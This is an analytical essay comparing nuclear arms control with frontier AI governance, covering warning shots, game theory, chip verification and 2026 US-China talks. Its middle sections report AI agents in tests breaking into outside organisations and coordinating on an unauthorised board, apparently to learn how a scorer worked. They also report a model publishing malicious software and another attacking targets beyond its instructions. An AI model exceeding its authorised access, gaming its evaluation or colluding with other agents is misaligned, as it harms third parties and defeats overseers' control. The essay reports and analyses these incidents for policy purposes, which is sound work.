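People knew that nuclear weapons were terrible in 1946, 1955, 1963, 1983 and 1987, but governments signed a treaty in only two of those years, 1963 and 1987. Something besides knowledge of the danger must therefore separate the successes from the failures. If we can identify it, we can ask whether it also holds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

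The political scientist John Kingdon, drawing on American health and transport policy, argued that a government changes course when people can no longer ignore a problem, experts already have a workable solution, and the politics are favourable, perhaps because of a new leader or a change in public mood. Such openings are short, and somebody has to be ready to push the solution through.

The 1963 test ban fits Kingdon's account well, since the problem and a proposed solution both existed years before the politics in Moscow became favourable. In 1946 Washington had a problem and a detailed plan, but Stalin wanted a bomb. The account's weakness is that favourable politics are much easier to recognise after a treaty than before one. Kingdon was also describing a single government, while a treaty needs favourable politics in at least two at once.

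An essay in The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and international coordination, uses Kingdon's ideas to examine when a "warning shot" leads to an international agreement. A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger plain but is not itself a global catastrophe. The essay finds that agreement is more likely when a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a remedy is ready.

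### Two reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier and added to the fear. The United States tightened its safety rules, and its power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Other governments studied the reports and improved operator training. They had little reason to seek a treaty, because the accident had harmed nobody abroad.

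On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. Moscow admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months governments adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to warn others of an accident whose radiation may reach them, and the other sets out how countries request and provide help.

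The Option Space gives much of the credit to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union was already a member, both blocs trusted the agency's experts, and its staff knew how to draft a treaty. Partly because of Three Mile Island, the agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which helped prepare the response to the later accident.

The table applies the five conditions to these accidents and to two other cases from the essay.

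| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Covid-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted institution | IAEA | IAEA | UN Environment Programme | World Health Organization |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Strong evidence | Disputed |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned interests | No shared need to act | Yes | Yes, once industry had substitutes | Only partly |
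| Ready remedy | National rules | Voluntary guidelines | Substitute chemicals | Vaccines, with no agreed way to share them |
| Result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without the United States |

The ozone case suggests that a clear cause may help without being essential. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what was making the ozone hole over Antarctica. DuPont, a leading maker of the suspected chemicals, had dropped its opposition after developing profitable alternatives.

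The essay's four cases can't show which conditions are necessary, and they were chosen partly because people who write about AI often mention them. Chernobyl also shows that a fast agreement may require little of governments. The conventions that followed it helped governments communicate in an emergency, as the 1963 hotline did, but didn't close any reactors or set a safety standard. Governments can accept help with communication much more easily than they can accept giving something up.

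### Seven conditions

The nuclear record suggests a slightly different list from the one drawn from disasters, because arms control asks rivals to limit something they want.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that people can see | Sick fishermen, strontium-90 in milk | Unlike so far |
| A clear cause | Debris that outside laboratories could analyse | Mostly unlike |
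| Harm that crosses borders | Fallout | Alike |
| Mutual vulnerability | Hard to doubt by the late 1960s | Disputed |
| State control | Almost complete | Unlike |
| A remedy that rivals can verify | Seismometers, aircraft, satellites | Disputed |
| A low cost of giving it up | Tests could continue underground | Unlike for a general halt, perhaps alike for narrow limits |

Two critical articles stress the lack of visible harm from AI. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) notes that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy" (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2026; published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*) argues that recent AI incidents are too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure, and that AI has had no moment like the bombings of 1945, when fear turned into political action.

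Both articles overstate Hiroshima's role in arms control, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted no treaty limit on nuclear testing until 18 years later. Fallout from the tests did more, because it reached people in peacetime and they could demand something specific, an end to testing. So agreement on AI may not require a catastrophe on the scale of Hiroshima, and a catastrophe might not produce agreement.

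According to CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, the danger from AI is more like nuclear winter than a sudden nuclear attack. If so, campaigners have reason to worry, because warnings of nuclear winter energised countries without nuclear weapons much more than they changed policy in the countries that had them.

People may react sooner to something being built nearby. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025, according to a count cited by Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Residents fought missile-defence sites in much the same way in 1969, and Nixon responded partly by moving the sites. Opponents of data centres often object to the electricity and water they use, so a government could satisfy many opponents without limiting what AI systems can do.

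The cause of an AI disaster might also be hard to establish. The Option Space points out that if AI disrupted a financial market, investigators would have to decide whether the model, the company that deployed it or a criminal who misused it was responsible. Detailed records can make this much easier, but the developer usually holds them. By contrast, chemists in Tokyo could analyse the ash from the *Lucky Dragon* even though Washington kept the ash's composition secret.

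AI is most like nuclear weapons in that it can harm people in other countries. Anyone can download a published model, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. Tests can harm outsiders too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. But victims of such harm gain little power over the countries responsible, as the Marshall Islanders found.

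### Would both sides lose?

Mutual vulnerability meant that neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war. It is much less clear whether anyone can win an AI race. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the race to two standard games. The scores in the table below are invented, and higher is better. The last row adds the possibility that the technology escapes control and ruins everyone, whoever builds it.

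| | Both slow down | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 each |
| Chicken | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 0 each |
| Ruin whoever builds it | 3 each | 0 each | 0 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race, though both would prefer that neither did. They can do better if they play repeatedly, since each can punish the other for cheating. Kluth thinks this is how deterrence became stable in the Cold War.

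In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A country that is certain its rival will race does better by slowing down, which gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Each country therefore tries to convince the other that it will never yield, and both may misjudge. Kluth thinks chicken describes AI better, because events could escape both sides' control.

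If any racer would ruin everyone, slowing down is never the worse choice. A government sure of this would stop on its own and want a treaty only to restrain others. Kluth quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", which fits the Prisoner's Dilemma instead. To change such a leader's policy, campaigners would have to convince him that the winner would suffer too. Describing how badly the loser would suffer might only make him race harder.

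Some strategists want to create mutual vulnerability deliberately. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could sabotage the other's AI projects and so deter it from trying to dominate. This would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A government knows when a nuclear bomb has exploded on its territory, but under this plan it would have to judge when a rival's project was about to succeed, and then attack in peacetime.

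*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes this proposal and two studies with different implications. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues use a mathematical model to suggest that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Rough equality could therefore make a treaty easier to negotiate, but also make an accident more likely until a treaty is signed.

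### Who could stop, and who could check?

In 1963, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan could each promise to stop atmospheric tests because nobody else in their countries had a bomb. By contrast, private companies build most frontier AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

Gibbons develops this objection in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026). An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly personal decision to release a dangerous model. But voters choose the president and Congress can impeach him, while executives answer to investors. She also uses the Pentagon's term "surety" for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Nuclear forces depend on keeping the weapons locked away, while AI companies make money by distributing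 their products widely.

Private ownership makes a technology harder for governments to control, but they have controlled other privately owned technologies. American power companies ran the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. An AI company would probably resist regulation more than DuPont did, because DuPont had a replacement product to sell.

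The most useful similarity between the two technologies is in verification. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. If each country could count the other's chips, they might be able to limit large training runs without inspecting every program.

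Hatz reports disagreement about how well this would work. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Copying a finished model also avoids the expense of training it. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that governments could make checking AI about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if they focused on hardware and developed the methods early.

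Nuclear history supports some of Baker's optimism, since satellites solved a problem that negotiators had failed to solve for years. But months after the experts of 1958 agreed on how to detect tests, Albert Latter found a way to muffle an underground explosion. Better training methods might similarly help an AI developer hide a forbidden model by training it with fewer chips in a smaller building. Inspectors would also learn developers' secrets, as Khrushchev feared they would at Soviet bases. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the quarrel over inspections in early 1963 for this reason.

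### The price of a limit

The test ban's signatories gave up little, because they could keep improving their weapons by testing underground. Countries would give up far more by agreeing to stop improving AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly amplify a country's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. The same systems also help companies write software and scientists design medicines. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear model largely because AI has so many uses.

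This is a strong argument against copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a weaker one against limits in general. Klyman and Piliero suggest restricting what governments do with AI rather than who has it. They cite the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships, and a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets through cyberattacks. The naval agreement is the better precedent, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the cyber pledge.

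A limit modelled on the test ban would stop one dangerous practice and allow other work to continue. Gibbons wants companies to contain their tests better, delay releasing more capable models if necessary, and strictly limit AI systems that improve themselves. Better containment should cost little compared with a frontier model. Limits on self-improvement could be as hard to negotiate as limits on warheads, because a government may expect its lead to come from self-improving systems.

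### Is the comparison useful at all?

The people building AI often compare it with the bomb. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the Manhattan Project to his employees and has compared himself with Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA when asked how governments should regulate AI.

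Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. They cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The same differences between AI and nuclear technology recur in these works: AI is software, it develops quickly, private companies dominate it, and there is no consensus about its risks.

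Hatz argues that the comparison can teach us something even where the cases differ. Terms from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, help people describe exactly how an AI race differs. The history also contains warnings. For instance, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, so an AI developer shouldn't count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind while it works on safety. Because governments once seriously discussed putting all dangerous atomic work under an international authority, similar ideas for AI are easier to propose.

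Her argument is convincing about vocabulary and imagination, but less so about warnings. A nuclear failure is a warning for AI only if its causes are also present in AI, so the two must still be alike in some ways. If a nuclear policy succeeded for reasons that don't apply to AI, its success is no reason to expect it to work for AI, but it isn't evidence that it will fail either. Her review also can't be used to estimate how many scholars accept the analogy, because she included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI.

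The *Foreign Affairs* article makes a different complaint, that admirers of nuclear governance exaggerate its success. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland found theirs too expensive. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. The article also notes that the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. All this fits the evidence that the treaties worked best when governments already had other reasons for restraint.

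### Acting before a disaster

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, still calls for rapid détente between the United States and China, based on AI arms control. He compares the present American lead in AI with the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and thinks Chinese leaders have good reason to be afraid. In May 2026 Anthropic urged Washington to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson worries that China might respond by trying to take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

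His comparison explains why an agreement would be valuable but suggests that it would be hard to get. The Baruch Plan failed during that monopoly, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles only after the Soviets had caught up. If the comparison holds, serious limits on AI may have to wait until China is closer to parity, or until leaders in both countries conclude that the country ahead is in as much danger as the one behind.

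Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. *Arms Control Today*, which published the article, summarises their proposal as a joint effort by governments, companies and experts to shape the technology before present choices become constraints. Nuclear precedents for this are limited. Governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before anyone had put them there, but renouncing something nobody has yet is easier than giving up a lead.

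*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than an international framework. The two approaches need not compete. American power companies created an institute after the Three Mile Island accident, and when Chernobyl made people want similar reform elsewhere, nuclear operators around the world founded an association modelled on that institute.

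Governments can also work on verification before they are ready to negotiate, as *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends. It proposes an exchange between experts on how to check limits on AI. Starting late can hurt negotiations, as the test ban talks show. American researchers corrected the Air Force's inflated count of Soviet earthquakes only in 1962, two years after the Paris summit had collapsed.

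## Have AI incidents moved governments as fallout did?

In 2026 AI systems being tested broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. As with the fallout of 1954, the danger spread beyond an experiment to outsiders in peacetime. By early December governments had opened investigations and signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, and the United States and China had started talks. None of these measures limited the capabilities of the systems that companies could build.

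### What the systems did

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview drew attention for its skill at hacking. Like the first hydrogen bomb test, it showed specialists how powerful the technology had become, but there was no victim to worry anyone else.

The July intrusion did have a victim, Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large number of AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Some of them broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

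METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

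On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests its staff had set up wrongly. The breaches went back to April. One model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google also disclosed breaches of outside organisations, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal connected with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

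### Who was harmed, and who noticed

These incidents are not known to have injured anyone. The victims were companies and public bodies, which had to find and repair whatever the agents had affected. Newspapers could photograph the burns on the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew, but the evidence of the Hugging Face attack is mostly a record of messages between programs.

The Australian case came closest to ordinary life, because nearly everyone in the country depends on Medicare, much as nearly every family in the 1950s drank milk. A database intrusion is as invisible to the public as strontium-90 was, but outsiders could measure fallout for themselves. Hugging Face could tell it had been attacked, but it was OpenAI that identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

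Attacks on computers can frighten the public if they interrupt something people need. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and some stations ran dry. Within three weeks the US government ordered pipeline companies to report attacks on their computers. The order was modest but binding. No AI agent was involved, but the episode suggests that the 2026 incidents drew little public attention because of what the agents happened to break into, and that an AI system with similar skills could cause a much more visible incident.

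### What governments did at home

The table lists the main American and US-Chinese measures of the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Scope | Legal force | Did officials tie it to an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley's probe of OpenAI | Domestic | Investigation | Yes, the Hugging Face attack |
| 25 September | US-China dialogue and incident channel | International | Political promise | Not in the announced terms |
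| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Domestic | Voluntary | Unclear |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission probe (date confirmed) | Domestic | Investigation | No, it began earlier |
| 16 November | Tighter limits on China's access to AI chips | American rules aimed at China | Binding | No |
| 19 November | Understanding on military AI | International | Political promise | No |

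The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack therefore can't be the reason it began, though it may have given the investigators more to ask about.

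Hawley's probe and an Australian inquiry are much more clearly connected to the incidents. Both are attempts to find out what went wrong, a sensible first step that doesn't commit anyone to a new rule.

The White House accord came closest to setting standards for the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026), the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry similarly inspected itself, but the government also tightened its rules.

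The companies reacted more strongly than any government. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September it announced a broader pause and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence of alarm than a statement. But a company can end its own pause whenever it likes. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, six days later.

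### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council published nearly the same words the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The most obvious difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government kept the usual term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the new name.

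The dates make it hard to credit any single incident with starting the US-China dialogue on AI. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 24 September that officials had already held a first session during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the next day that its agents had probed American government websites, too late to have started the dialogue. In May 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI.

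The terms of the agreement suggest that the incidents had a little more influence. An incident channel is roughly what two governments would want after learning that an American company's AI agents had broken into computers without permission, just as the 1963 hotline was a fitting response to the Cuban missile crisis. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the breach wasn't a deliberate attack.

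But the dialogue may owe as much to trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), and both men also run the trade negotiations. The talks therefore have senior leaders and a regular timetable, which many discussions between experts lack. But a quarrel over tariffs could disrupt the talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

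In the same Straits Times article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, suggests another motive. He thinks Trump feels free to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, the circumstances differ from those of the missile talks, which began only when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An American lead may give Washington less reason to accept a limit, even if it makes talking easier.

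### An incident line without a definition of an incident

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before an emergency arises. A channel is useful for building that habit even if nobody ever sends an urgent message through it. In an emergency, though, the officials at each end need to know what to report, and the governments haven't published any threshold. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count. The governments also haven't said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

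Earlier agreements of this kind were more precise. The 1963 hotline memorandum specified the equipment and the route of the cable. The convention that followed Chernobyl defined which accidents a country must report and listed the facts it must supply, including the accident's time and place and the likely spread of radiation.

The events of 2026 show why the definition matters. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so their case might not have counted as an incident between the United States and China. The Australian case crossed a border, but Australia is not a party to the channel. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That would cover a case in which an American AI agent reached a Chinese hospital.

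Even then, a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to identify its agents as the likely cause, and Anthropic disclosed some breaches about three months after they happened. Both delays were longer than Moscow's two-day silence after Chernobyl. An incident channel would therefore work much better if each country also required its companies to watch for such breaches and report them quickly.

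### What followed in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific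 safety mechanism.

The next day, Bessent announced a more definite result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. The report also raises the question of what human involvement would mean in practice. A commander might approve a whole operation once or have to confirm every strike. An army that relies heavily on AI could meet the first standard but not the second.

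Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of operation, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that nobody has explained how either country would check the other's compliance. The 2026 incidents had nothing to do with weapons. Companies lost control of their own tests, and an agreement about military commanders does little to prevent that from happening again.

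The two governments scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but it is not clear whether the session took place. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### The case for expecting a warning shot to work

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a warning shot will prompt governments to act in time. History gives this hope some support. In 1946 Sylvia Eberhart expected Americans to react strongly to any incident that brought the bomb's danger close, and the reaction to the *Lucky Dragon* eight years later showed that she was largely right.

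The incidents of 2026 provide some support too. They persuaded companies to delay valuable products, prompted inquiries in two countries and probably helped to put AI on the agenda of two summits. Governments also reacted quickly by the standards of the 1950s. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel within eleven weeks of the Hugging Face attack, whereas the nuclear powers took more than four years after Castle Bravo to stop testing. The channel is a much smaller concession than a test moratorium, and so easier to agree on quickly, but it is too early to conclude that the incidents have failed to move governments.

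*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in detail against relying on such events. It dates from August 2025, so 2026 provides a partial test of its predictions.

### Would anyone recognise the warning?

The supplement predicts that early signs of danger will be easy to explain away. It notes that AI systems had already tried to escape in laboratory experiments, but only some of the time and in artificial situations, and that they may have been playing a role. It expects that by the time such attempts become more serious, people will be used to them. It describes the response up to 2025 as a "collective shrug".

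That description no longer fits. The July agents broke into a real company, and senators, journalists and regulators took notice. But METR's findings still support more than one interpretation. If the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, one person can reasonably see them as overeager students and another as several hundred programs joining an unauthorised attack. The findings don't establish which interpretation should worry a legislator more.

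Attacks by criminals are harder still to interpret. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and it was unclear whether the attacker had used AI. A pandemic might leave even less evidence of AI's role, since a virus designed with an AI system might not look different from other viruses.

People may also blame an accident on a mistake in the test. Anthropic attributed its breaches to tests its staff had misconfigured, just as American officials blamed the wind for Castle Bravo's fallout. Anthropic's explanation is probably true, and airlines became safe by fixing ordinary mistakes. But the explanation leaves out why the models broke into other people's computers once a mistake gave them the chance.

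British government testers have some evidence on that point. They gave a version of GPT-6 Astra, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, a task in a simulated network. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its instructions by tampering with software that others would install. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent of runs. A misconfigured internet connection can't explain the behaviour, because the whole network was simulated. The result doesn't show how often the released version, with its safeguards on, would do the same.

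The supplement contrasts AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon did so. AI developers can't trace a model's behaviour to a faulty part, and usually retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. METR showed that an investigator can now reconstruct what hundreds of agents did, but such a reconstruction mostly shows what happened, not what in the model caused it.

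### Would it come in time, and would governments respond well?

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement also argues that the most dangerous kind of AI will give no warning. A system clever enough to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any accident we survive must involve a weaker system, and the lessons people learn from it may apply only to weaker systems. Nothing that happened in 2026 can confirm or refute this. The incidents show that weaker systems can cause accidents while their developers can still switch them off, which gives governments some time to act. How much time depends on how fast the next systems improve. The three months before Anthropic's disclosure is a long delay in a field where companies release new models every few weeks.

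Governments can also respond badly to a shock. The supplement cites the Covid-19 pandemic. Many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have started it, yet governments did not jointly restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though according to a note in the supplement, the United States was moving to stop public funding for such work in 2025. The supplement also describes a hypothetical case in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then demand permission to move faster so that they can build defences.

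Bessent made a similar argument for the American government in the interview in which he described the agreement on military AI. He said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department had tightened the limits on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. On 1 December China's Ministry of Commerce complained that these rules were meant to hold back Chinese AI (United Daily News).

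But the race began before these incidents. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the November rules came during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying at the chip designer Nvidia. The hacking incidents made AI look like a better weapon, much as the Bikini tests persuaded the American military to recommend keeping its lead in atomic bombs. An official who already wants to win an arms race can cite either kind of event as a reason to continue.

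The supplement accepts that a modest disaster could still produce a drastic response if people in government had one ready. Its example is the American invasion of Iraq. Iraq had little to do with the attacks of September 2001, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government. This is an uncomfortable model for anyone who wants sensible policy, but it shows that a government's response to a crisis depends heavily on which proposals are ready when the crisis comes.

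In the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri sensibly proposes that Washington and Beijing next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). China already requires companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch, although the assessment mostly covers political content. The September accord, by contrast, leaves American companies to police themselves. A shared rule would therefore require a bigger change in Washington, where the president has said he will not let anyone stifle the technology.

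## Have warnings of extinction changed minds about AI?

Three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, prominent AI researchers and company heads warned that the technology might kill everyone. The atomic scientists of 1945 could point to two ruined cities, but people who warn about AI have mostly had to argue from systems that nobody has built yet. Their campaigns are therefore a good test of how far argument persuades people without a demonstration.

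### From one sentence to the Security Council

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, circulated a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. The statement contained no specific proposals, which probably made it easier for the heads of competing companies to sign.

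Later campaigners asked for much more. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods, and they wanted a worldwide agreement to stop anyone from doing so.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (*Statement on Superintelligence*, posted by plex, 2025). The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon (*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*,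 Hardin, 2026). The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement did not explain how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people often agree on an aim first and work out the details later, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the time the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it, 1,324 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination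 to pace automated research*. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, describes it as a request to prepare for slowing down later (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and getting governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. On 23 September both men briefed the UN Security Council on the danger, the Associated Press reported. They spoke for two companies, whereas Bernard Baruch had presented the American government's plan to the United Nations in 1946.

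### Concern rose early, then levelled off

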